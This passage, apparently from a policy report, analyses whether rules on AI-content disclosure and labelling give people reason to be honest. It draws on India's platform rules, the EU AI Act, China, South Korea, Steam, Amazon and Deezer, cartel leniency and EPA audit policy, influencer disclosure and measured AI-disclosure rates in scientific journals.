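India ties online platforms' immunity to disclosures by their users. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", such as social media platforms and search engines, from liability for what their users post. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) explains that this protection is conditional on due diligence. Government rules define due diligence, which since February 20, 2026 has included asking users to disclose synthetic media.

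The central provision, rule 4(1A), applies to social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* sets out three steps a platform must take before it lets anyone publish:

- It must obtain the user's declaration of whether the content is synthetic.
- It must use reasonable technical measures to check that declaration.
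- It must put a clear label on anything the user or the check identifies as synthetic.

The law firm JSA's summary, *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), states that the law deems a platform to have failed in its due diligence if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaks the rules. The government told Parliament in July that platforms lose their section 79 immunity if they do not comply with the rules, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

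The person who makes the declaration therefore has no immunity at stake. If a user uploads an AI-made video and admits it, the video gets a label. If she denies it and the platform's software misses the lie, the video goes up without one. A user who breaks the rules can lose her account, and a victim of unlawful content may learn who posted it. But the threat of losing immunity only gives the platform a reason to check what users declare. It doesn't encourage users to be truthful.

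The form is better designed than the American copyright application because a user can't hide AI use just by leaving a blank. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a legally non-binding set of answers from the responsible ministry, gives the example of a platform asking "AI-generated: Yes/No".

The question in that example is broader than the rule behind it. The rules define synthetic content as audio or visual material that seems real and depicts a person or event in a way viewers could mistake for the real thing. This generally excludes text, and it also excludes our illustrator's AI-generated cartoon forest. JSA notes that the October 2025 draft was broader and would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the image. An honest user answering a simple yes-or-no question may declare far more than the law requires, and the labels would then mix convincing deepfakes with harmless drawings.

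Platforms can collect users' declarations more easily than they can check them. Suppose users upload a million videos a day, 5% of them synthetic, and the platform's detector catches 90% of the synthetic videos but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. Each day, the detector would flag 45,000 synthetic videos and 47,500 real ones. The human rights group WITNESS, in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), objects that genuine footage of abuses could be wrongly labeled synthetic in this way, and that the rules give users no means of appeal.

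A platform has little reason to worry about removing content by mistake. The rules protect its immunity when it removes content in compliance with them, but it can lose that immunity entirely if it fails to act on synthetic content. In *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026), the Indian digital rights organization SFLC.in predicts too much monitoring and censorship, because a platform can lose its immunity "upon mere awareness" of a violation. AMCHAM India's *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), written for American companies operating in India, argues that most intermediaries cannot verify what users post, and asks the government to withdraw immunity only for wilful non-compliance.

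If good-faith effort were always enough, a platform could install a weak detector, record that it had done so and keep its immunity. To prevent this, regulators would need a minimum standard of accuracy, which the rules do not contain.

The rules also have no effect on a company that has no immunity to lose. When asked whether AI chatbots count as intermediaries, the minister replied that it depends on the nature of the service. A company whose system creates the content itself may not be an intermediary, in which case withdrawing section 79 protection would not affect it.

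The rules have been in force for less than a year, and neither the ministry nor the large platforms appear to have published how many users declare synthetic content or how often the checks contradict their declarations. The government has meanwhile proposed a draft amendment that would require a visual label to stay on screen for the whole length of the content (SFLC.in, 2026). If viewers dislike AI material, this more conspicuous label would increase the disclosure penalty and the temptation to answer "No".

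### What cartels did when offered immunity

Competition authorities have the longest experience of rewarding confession. The U.S. Justice Department began offering leniency to members of price-fixing cartels in 1978, but prosecutors kept wide discretion and few companies came forward. In August 1993, the Department made immunity from criminal prosecution automatic for the first company to confess, if no investigation was under way. It also extended protection to managers who cooperated, and allowed leniency in some cases after an investigation had begun. According to the Department, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

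A rise in leniency applications does not prove that fewer cartels exist, because nobody can count the hidden ones. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by using the timing of discoveries. If leniency helped authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump right after the policy changed. If it also deterred companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there would be fewer left to find.

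Miller fitted a model of how industries move in and out of collusion to every criminal case the Justice Department brought against a cartel over 20 years. He estimated that leniency raised the rate at which cartels were detected by 62% and cut the rate at which they formed by 59%. If a cartel had previously faced a 15% chance of discovery each year, a 62% increase would raise that chance to about 24%, and its chance of being caught within five years would rise from 56% to 75%.

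These estimates come from one policy change in one country, without a comparison group. Penalties for price-fixing also became harsher during the 1990s, which could account for part of the drop. The split between better detection and better deterrence depends on the model's assumptions about undetected cartels. Still, the initial jump and later fall would be hard to explain if leniency had no effect.

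The programme works by making each conspirator fear that another will confess first. Suppose a two-company cartel has a 10% chance of being discovered by investigators. If each company also thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will confess, its risk of punishment if it stays silent rises to 37%. Each then has more reason to confess, and knows that the other does too. Only the first to confess gets full immunity, so waiting is risky. The programme therefore increases a modest threat of detection, but investigators must still create some threat at the start, because two companies that feel entirely safe have no reason to confess.

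The Justice Department could not stop customers from suing a company that confessed for three times their losses. In 2004 Congress limited a cooperating company's liability to the actual harm it had caused. The same problem seems to have returned elsewhere. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reported in *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) that applications worldwide had fallen by more than half since 2015. Many competition lawyers blame the growth of private damages claims. A leniency programme that worked for twenty years can therefore weaken when confessing leads to higher damages, even if the reward stays the same.

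### What polluters did when offered smaller fines

Under the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds its own violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. The EPA may still collect whatever money the company saved by breaking the law. The company does not have to report before other companies do, but it must report before an inspector or a lawsuit would have exposed the problem. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

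Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compared facilities that used this policy with others that did not. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently experienced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Inspectors don't choose facilities at random, and those with a troubled record may have more to report, so the link with inspections doesn't prove that inspections cause self-reporting. The results do fit the cartel evidence, in that a reward for disclosure worked alongside the threat of discovery and did not replace it.

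*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often involved paperwork than pollution. An AI rule could produce the same result, with many people disclosing minor uses, such as an AI-drawn tree, and few disclosing major ones, such as an AI-written book.

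*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) offers the most encouraging evidence on whether honesty lasts. It found that companies that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. Lighter inspection is a valuable reward for companies that have really changed, but it also makes it easier for others to report something trivial and then relax their efforts to comply.

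Short and Toffel (2010) studied which industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with the worst records were the least likely to follow through. Routine surveillance therefore seems to encourage candour better than explicit threats do, and voluntary programmes seem to work least well for the companies whose honesty matters most.

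### Which of these pressures exist for AI use

The older programmes forgive an offence, whereas using AI is normally legal, so leniency can work only where a penalty already exists for making a false declaration or breaching a disclosure mandate. The schemes also differ in who might expose a person who stays silent.

| Scheme | Who else could expose the hidden fact | Who looks for it | What disclosure earns |
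|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel leniency | Every other member | Criminal investigators | Immunity for the first to confess |
| EPA Audit Policy | Employees, neighbours | Inspectors | A smaller fine |
| Utah safe harbour | Sometimes the customer | A state agency, helped by complaints | Escape from fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| RISE Act | Employees, outside testers, injured clients | No agency | Immunity for errors in professional use |
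| India's platform rule | Anyone who recognizes the fake | The platform's software | A label for the user, continued immunity for the platform |

Our illustrator works alone, so she has no accomplice who might confess before her, and no inspector visits her studio. The image generator's company may have records of her prompts, but it has no reason to volunteer them against its own customer. A film studio is more exposed because dozens of employees and freelancers know how it made a film, and some of them will leave on bad terms. Lawmakers could increase that risk by rewarding insiders who report false declarations, but this would also encourage false accusations.

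The Copyright Office could adopt the EPA's condition on timing. An owner who corrected a registration before anyone challenged it might keep statutory damages for the human part of the work, while one who waited for a lawsuit would lose them. Owners would then have a reason to do this early, but few would unless they thought somebody might otherwise find out.

Developers are in a position more like that of polluters. Their products are in public use, so outside researchers can test them for defects that a model card leaves out, and thousands of professionals may run into the same failure. Employees know what the internal tests found. If the RISE Act paired its immunity with an agency that sampled model cards and reran the tests, it would have most of what made the Audit Policy work. Like the EPA, it could also forgive only part of the liability, sparing candid developers punitive damages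 while letting injured clients recover their actual losses.

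## Labelling rules as a condition of selling or publishing

Losing the right to sell a product usually hurts a company more than a fine, so making sales conditional on disclosure should be a strong incentive. Governments rarely do this. The European Union, China and South Korea all require people to label AI material, but they mostly fine those who don't. The organizations that can reject a book or game because its maker didn't answer truthfully about AI use are mostly private companies.

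### The European Union: a mark from the maker, a label from the publisher

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the people and organisations that use them professionally. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 50*), providers must put a machine-readable mark on the images, audio, video and text their systems produce, so that software can recognise them. Deployers must tell the public when they use AI to make deepfakes or to produce text published to inform people on matters of public interest.

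These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that amendments adopted that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but that the only concession on labelling was to give providers of generators already on the market four more months to start marking their output. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that this period ended on December 2. Nobody has to label old material, but an article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published in September does need a label.

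The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude two large groups from the duty to label. Private individuals are excluded even if they spread a deepfake on social media. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's material are also excluded, though the Commission strongly encourages them to keep the marks intact.

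Our illustrator sells her work, so she counts as a deployer. Her cartoon forest needs no label, because a deepfake has to look real. A photorealistic forest in a travel brochure might need one even if no such forest exists, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* extends the definition of a deepfake to places that could plausibly exist. The company that provides her image generator must mark both pictures.

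Publishers don't have to label AI text if someone is legally responsible for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it. The reviewer has to examine the substance, so correcting the spelling isn't enough. Labelling a news article therefore amounts to admitting that nobody checked it properly, which few publishers will want to do. They can avoid the label by doing the review or by falsely claiming to have done it, and an inspector who sees only the article can't tell which they did.

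Even an honest newsroom may not know what to label. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that it isn't feasible to track where a passage came from when editors rework a text repeatedly and the AI model's output varies from run to run. It concludes that adding labels at the end of such a process can't satisfy Article 50.

### What a missing label costs in Europe

Large companies that break Article 50 face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A freelance illustrator with a turnover of €40,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €1,200. If labelling a realistic picture would cost her €1,000 in sales and the fine is her only concern, she is better off labelling it only if the chance of being fined is above 83%. An advertising group with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up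 to €60 million, so if staying silent would save it €1 million, it is better off labelling when the chance of being fined is above 2%.

These are maximum fines, and authorities must weigh how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. The rule still gives big companies far more reason to be honest than it gives freelancers.

Article 50 does not ban the sale of an unlabelled picture, and the power to remove something from the market applies to AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, EU product-surveillance law covers every AI system under the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 79* provides for withdrawing systems that present a risk. An authority might use this power against a generator that produces unmarked deepfakes, but it is unclear whether a missing mark alone would count as such a risk.

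National authorities do most of the checking, and anyone may send them a complaint. The EU's AI Office checks systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI features inside the largest platforms. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Denmark still had no national supervisor when the labelling rules took effect, the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

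Poland's AI office began work on October 28. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), describes it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system. Because the labelling duties are only four months old and the authorities are so new, Europe has almost no enforcement record by which to judge the rule.

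### A voluntary code that works like a weak safe harbour

The closest thing to a disclosure condition in the European scheme is a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. Companies that sign it get easier supervision. Authorities will focus on whether they have kept the code's commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission reasons that signatories deserve more trust because they will be open about the measures they take.

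Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) sets out what providers promise in return:

- Images, audio and video spread online must carry two marks, signed metadata (information stored in the file about its origin) and a watermark that people can't perceive.
- Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't hold metadata, so it carries only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 words, carries nothing.
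- Providers must offer a free tool that detects the marks. For plain text they may limit access to verified experts such as authorities, researchers and journalists, because the results are less reliable.

A publisher who buys the illustrator's picture could therefore run it through a free detector, but a reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote an online article might have no tool to check it with.

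The European Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 on November 18. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed the provider section. The list covers the big generators well but only a tiny share of the businesses that use them, since almost any European company with a marketing department could qualify as a deployer. Companies that already planned to comply had the most reason to sign, so the list can't show that the lighter supervision made anyone more honest.

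### China: three labels for three degrees of certainty

China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, impose duties on everyone who handles AI material. The English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels hidden in a file's data. Companies that generate content must add an implicit label with their name or code and a reference number for the item, and many must also add an explicit label. Users who publish AI material must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or supply tools for doing so.

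Platforms, which have no labelling duty under Article 50 in Europe, have to check every upload in China. What they tell viewers depends on the evidence they find:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label that identifies the file as AI-made | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| No hidden label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

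Suppose a woman in Shanghai generates a realistic video of a flood. If she uploads the original file, the platform reads its hidden label and tells viewers that the video is AI-generated, whatever she declares. If she films her screen and uploads the recording, the new file has no hidden label. The platform then tells viewers that the video "may be" AI-generated if she declares the AI use. If she doesn't declare it, the platform describes the video as "suspected" AI-generated only if its software detects a visible label or some other trace. Otherwise, viewers get no notice.

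The platform thus trusts a hidden label more than a user's word. This ranking of evidence makes sense, but it gives users a poor incentive. Admitting to AI use always brings a "may be" label, while hiding it brings a "suspected" label only if the software works. Suppose the woman would lose 1,000 views with either label and the software catches 60% of such videos. She would lose 1,000 views if she declared her AI use and 600 on average if she stayed silent.

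These rules need some further punishment to back them up. The measures contain no fines of their own and refer violations to regulators, who act under other laws. India's platform rule has the same weakness.

Other provisions do more to expose false declarations. A platform that applies any of the three labels must also write its details and information about the content into the file. The next platform can read this, so a video that one platform has caught is more likely to keep its label as it spreads. A popular item should therefore become more likely to be discovered with every copy, unless someone strips the data again. Mistakes would spread the same way. If one platform wrongly marks a photographer's genuine picture as suspected AI, others could repeat the label, and the measures include no procedure for contesting it.

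Under the second provision, a company may give users who want it a copy without the visible label, if its user agreement makes clear that they are then responsible for labelling. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, so an investigator who doubts a user's denial of AI use can look for a record there. American defendants who suspect hidden AI use in a copyright claim cannot count on having such a log.

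China's labelling measures come close to making market access for apps conditional on disclosing AI use. An app store reviewing a new app must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check the developer's labelling materials. The measures don't explicitly require the store to reject an app that fails this check, but a developer who can't produce the materials is likely to have trouble getting the app listed. Because the developer has a product to launch and the store checks the disclosure before launch, a false answer is much riskier than a user's silence about AI use in one video.

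### South Korea: a correction first, a fine much later

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that only AI businesses have to label generated output, and that the rules are more flexible for output that stays inside their service than for output a user takes elsewhere. These businesses are companies that develop AI or offer services built on it, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. An illustrator who uses somebody else's image generator doesn't appear to have to label the result.

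The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act leniently. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, there are no criminal penalties, and the ministry first orders a company to correct the problem. Only a company that ignores the order can be fined, up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The law firm Cooley (2026), however, lists failing to notify users as a ground for a fine in itself.

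The difference matters a good deal for honesty, because if an order must always come before a fine, a company can leave its output unlabelled until the ministry notices, then comply and pay nothing. The question is theoretical for now, since the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it investigates or fines anybody.

The ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, but a missing label would rarely do that. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the U.S. International Trade Administration's guidance for exporters, advises American companies to address AI governance before they enter the Korean market. That is a prudent way to avoid a fine, but the labelling duty does not work as a condition of selling there.

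### Steam: a question every game must answer

Valve runs Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and can refuse to sell a game there. In mid-2023 it was rejecting games with AI art unless developers could show that they owned the rights to the AI's training material. Few could have shown this, since they hadn't trained the models. In January 2024 Valve began asking for a declaration instead. Developers now describe any AI content they made in advance and, if the game generates content during play, explain how they will prevent illegal output. Valve publishes much of this declaration on the game's store page.

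Ichiro Lambe of the company Totally Human Media counted 7,818 games with an AI declaration in July 2025, about 7% of everything on Steam. In April 2024 there were about 1,000, or 1.1%. Among games released in 2025, nearly one in five had a declaration.

That is far higher than the roughly 1% of recent American copyright registrations that declare AI material. Game studios may use more AI than other registrants. Steam also asks every developer directly about AI use, whereas a copyright applicant can leave a box blank, and a studio that lies risks removal from the store where it makes most of its money. The totals don't show how much each of these factors matters.

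Independent estimates of AI use are higher than the declarations, but they measure something broader. In the Game Developers Conference's 2025 industry survey, about a third of developers said they used generative AI tools themselves and about half said their company did. A studio that uses a chatbot only for emails or budgeting would count in the survey but have nothing to declare on Steam. Valve narrowed its question in January 2026 to make clear that it covers content players see or hear, not tools that help developers work faster. Declarations from before and after that change are therefore hard to compare.

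Some developers disclose AI use only after others have noticed it. In December 2024, players mocked a loading screen in *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* because its zombie Santa Claus seemed to have six fingers. The following February, about four months after the game's release, a statement appeared on its Steam page that the team had used generative AI for some assets. The late disclosure caused the publisher some embarrassment, but the game stayed on sale.

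The organisers of the Indie Game Awards were much stricter. In December 2025 they took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The studio had agreed on entry that it had used no generative AI, but it had used some AI-made textures as placeholders, and a few were still in the game at release. The studio later replaced them. It lost the prizes over a small amount of AI in a game that people had overwhelmingly made by hand. As with patents, such a severe penalty may push careful studios to declare AI use whether or not they used it.

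Tim Sweeney, who runs the rival Epic Games Store, argued in November 2025 that AI labels make no sense for game shops because nearly all future games will involve AI. If he is right, almost every store page will carry the declaration and buyers will learn nothing from it. Valve's narrower question partly addresses this problem, since players may still want to know whether a person drew the art even if every studio's programmers use AI.

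### Amazon: a question whose answer buyers never see

Since September 2023, authors who publish through Amazon's self-publishing service have had to tell the company whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. They must declare a chapter written by a chatbot even if they rewrote it heavily, but not one they wrote themselves and had a chatbot polish. The finished chapters could look much the same, so Amazon would have to rely on the author's account of who wrote the first draft.

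Amazon does not show buyers the author's answer about AI use. An honest author therefore faces almost no disclosure penalty, which should make truthful answers more common than on Steam. Researchers learn nothing from the answers either, because Amazon does not appear to have published how many authors declare AI use or how many books it has removed over a false answer.

Outsiders can only estimate what the answers should have been. In 2025 Originality.ai, a company that sells AI detection software, scanned 558 books published in Amazon's herbal remedies category between January and September and judged that AI had probably written 82% of them. Quick, cheap books are easy to produce in this category, so the figure can't stand for Amazon as a whole, and the company profits from alarm about AI text. Even if the figure is exactly right, it is not evidence of lying, because all of those authors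 may have told Amazon the truth, and Amazon could have held a complete and accurate register of AI books that customers couldn't consult.

Soon after Amazon began asking authors about their use of AI, it also limited them to publishing three new titles a day. The limit does not depend on honest answers. It has little effect on a novelist who hides her use of a chatbot, but it restrains people who upload hundreds of books, who are the least likely to answer truthfully.

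### Deezer: checking the song instead of asking the uploader

The French music service Deezer uses its own software to detect songs made with popular generators such as Suno and Udio, so it can count AI songs without depending on uploaders to disclose them. In January 2025 it reported receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, a tenth of the music it received. That rose to more than 30,000 a day, or 28%, by September 2025 and about 60,000, or 39%, by January 2026.

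Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, but it doesn't ban them. Access is still conditional in a sense, because a song that isn't recommended will find few listeners. Uploaders can't avoid these limits by failing to disclose AI use, which is the main advantage over Steam's and Amazon's approach.

Deezer said in 2025 that AI songs accounted for about 0.5% of streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that bots played the songs to collect royalties. People running such schemes are unlikely to disclose that their songs are AI-generated. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, which removes their reason for uploading the songs.

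Deezer's count covers only songs that AI generated entirely. It leaves out songs where a singer used AI for the drum track or a songwriter recorded a chatbot's lyrics, and in these cases only the musician knows whether AI was used. The count's accuracy also depends on software that has to keep up with each new generator.

### When auditors post the fakes themselves

The main difficulty in measuring disclosure is not knowing which material was made with AI. Auditors of platform labels avoid this by making the AI material themselves, uploading it and checking what label appears. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, did this with 516 posts on several large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of the posts. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

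A smaller test that October by the *Washington Post* shows that labels can go missing when platforms don't pass on what an AI generator has disclosed. Its reporters uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The video carried signed metadata about its origin, but only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where viewers had to look for it.

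That kind of metadata is one of the two marks the EU's code now requires. A mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it, and under Article 50, European law lets platforms choose whether to do so. The Chinese measures require platforms to check the file. Both tests took place before the European duties applied, so repeating them would fairly test whether the code has changed anything.

Neither audit measured whether users tell the truth, because the auditors acted as the users. An ordinary post may lack a label for many reasons. The generator may not have marked the file, editing software may have removed the mark, or the platform may have ignored it. The user may have lied, forgotten or not known the rule, and in Europe a private user has no duty to label. An auditor who finds 1,000 unlabelled AI videos on a platform can't tell from the videos alone why each one lacks a label.

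Auditors could learn more by uploading the same video with its metadata intact, with the metadata removed, and with an honest declaration, then comparing the labels. This would distinguish technical failures from a platform's refusal to act. To measure users' honesty, they would still need to know how other people made their videos, and the platforms and AI companies hold most of those records.

### Influencers and paid endorsements

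Rules on paid endorsements are an older test of whether people label something that audiences dislike and can't easily see. An influencer's post praising a face cream can look identical whether the influencer bought the cream, received it free or was paid thousands of euros. EU consumer law has long required disclosure of the payment.

In February 2024 the European Commission published the results of a sweep in which authorities in 22 member states, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers. Although 97% published commercial content, only one in five consistently disclosed it. Thirty-eight percent did not use the labels that platforms provide, such as Instagram's "paid partnership" notice, and some used vaguer words such as "collaboration". The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

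A sweep is not a random sample, since authorities may look where they expect violations. The one-in-five figure counts only influencers who disclosed consistently, and many of the others disclosed some of the time. Even so, most of these influencers broke a well-known rule in posts that competitors, customers and regulators could see.

In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts about a large set of brands. They estimated that 96% of sponsored posts by influencers didn't disclose the sponsorship, and that this share fell only slightly over the years even though regulators were enforcing the rules more strongly. They had to infer which posts were sponsored, so the exact figure is uncertain, but an error big enough to reverse the conclusion seems unlikely.

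An AI rule would be harder to enforce. When a brand pays an influencer, investigators can check the contract and bank records or question the brand. The illustrator has no sponsor, and outside China no labelling law described here requires the company behind her image generator to keep a log for investigators.

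## False and missing declarations in scientific publishing

Scientific publishing is the best-measured test of whether people tell the truth about using AI when a benefit depends on it. Many journals and conferences require authors to declare their AI use as a condition of publication. Chatbots leave statistical traces in prose, so researchers can use published papers to estimate how many authors in a large group used AI and compare that with what the group declared. The estimates are rough, and they cover only writing because it is rarely possible to tell from a finished paper whether a chatbot suggested the hypothesis or wrote the code.

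Honesty should also be an easy choice in scientific publishing. An illustrator who admits to AI use loses part of her copyright claim, but most journals will publish a paper that AI helped to write if the authors disclose it. An honest author therefore bears only the disclosure penalty. If she values publication at $10,000 and would lose $1,000 worth of reputation by admitting AI use, she is better off telling the truth as long as a lie has more than a 10% chance of losing her the publication.

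### What published papers admit

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 highly cited journals and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure.

He and Bu estimated how much AI text the papers contained by counting adjectives in the abstracts, because chatbots use some adjectives far more than people do. They treated each large batch of abstracts as a mix of human and AI writing and calculated which mix best fitted the adjective counts. This method works for groups of papers but can't identify individual authors who used AI.

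AI text increased just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. This is weak evidence against disclosure rules, which are meant to get authors to declare AI use rather than avoid it. The disclosure rate is more relevant. Only 76 (0.1%) of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed in their full text that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 with signs of it. That ratio implies signs of AI in about 17% of papers.

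Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and those journals made up roughly the same share of all the journals studied. If they also published about 70% of all the papers, the policies made no visible difference to disclosure. But 76 papers are a small sample, and some of the policies may be too recent to have had an effect.

The 40-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates how many authors were dishonest. He and Bu counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references, and a few only on the submission form or in a cover letter. The method also can't distinguish abstracts written by a chatbot from those where it only tidied the grammar, a use that many journals don't require authors to declare.

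Results from a single journal are similar. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*, a general medical journal, through a commercial detector. It flagged none of the articles published in January 2022 and 11.3% of those published in March 2025. Of the 195 flagged articles, only six disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. Nine unflagged articles also disclosed AI help, so the detector may miss light use.

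Authors seem to tell editors more about their AI use than readers learn. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open* between September 2023 and May 2025. Wolfrath and colleagues found such a declaration in only 0.2% of the published articles they examined. Part of the gap arises because the second study counted only help with the text and included articles from before the journal's disclosure rule. Even so, anyone who judges authors' honesty from published papers alone will probably underestimate it.

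### What authors answer when a form asks them

The JAMA Network, which publishes 13 medical journals, has asked every submitting author about AI use since August 2023. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that authors declared it in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted up to October 2025, with the rate rising from 1.7% to 6.0% over that period. The BMJ Group, another medical publisher, made its questions about AI use compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted 1,431 declarations (5.7%) in the next 25,114 research manuscripts.

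The BMJ rate is 13 times the highest quarterly rate that He and Bu found in published papers. The two rates measure different things, but asking directly does seem to help, as it may have on Steam.

The 5.7% is still far below the 50% to 76% of researchers who said they used AI in their research in surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite, but the gap doesn't measure undeclared use. A researcher who once asked a chatbot to find articles counts as a user in such a survey and may have nothing to declare about a particular manuscript. Measuring undeclared use properly requires checking the same manuscripts for both declarations and signs of AI.

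The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran detection software on abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals. The software flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024, but only 40 of the 18,467 submitted before ChatGPT existed, so false positives can explain very little of the increase.

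AACR then examined 7,177 manuscripts submitted between January and June 2025. The software flagged 36% of the abstracts, but only 9% of all the manuscripts came with a disclosure of AI use, so at least three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) gives the share of authors who disclosed their AI use as less than 25%.

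This is the strongest evidence of missing declarations in journals, because the rule covered all these authors and both figures come from the same manuscripts. It doesn't show why authors didn't declare AI use. The software can't tell whether AI wrote, translated or edited a passage, and authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI text. A researcher who wrote an abstract in Korean and had a chatbot translate it may sincerely believe she wrote it herself.

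### A conference where most authors disclosed

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, told authors to disclose any use of a chatbot, both in the paper and on the submission form. It warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found a disclosure statement in 12,577 of the 19,525 submissions, or 64%.

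In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. Authors had already submitted their papers by then, so only an earlier, milder warning could have influenced what they wrote.

No one seems to have counted the papers rejected for failing to disclose AI use. ICLR (2026) reports 779 rejections without peer review, 4% of submissions, for procedural and content violations of every kind. The organisers say they enforced the AI rules on papers largely by looking for references to publications that don't exist. They also ran detectors on every submission, but only to select papers for a human to check. An author who hid extensive AI use and checked her references therefore ran little risk of rejection. The number of papers that ICLR rejected solely for not disclosing AI use is probably much closer to zero than to 779.

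A scan of ICLR submissions, reported in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), classed 61% as mostly or entirely human-written and found more than 50% AI text in 9%. In the journals, signs of AI were far more common than disclosures, but at ICLR disclosures were more common. Nobody appears to have matched the disclosure statements to the scan, so it is unclear whether the 9%, about 1,750 papers, disclosed AI use.

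Authors mostly disclosed minor uses of AI, just as companies mostly disclosed minor violations under the EPA's Audit Policy. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, 16% mentioned code and about 2% mentioned generating synthetic data. This may be because far more researchers use AI for editing than for anything else. Almost half of the statements also listed tasks for which the authors said they had not used AI, and these claims are hard to check.

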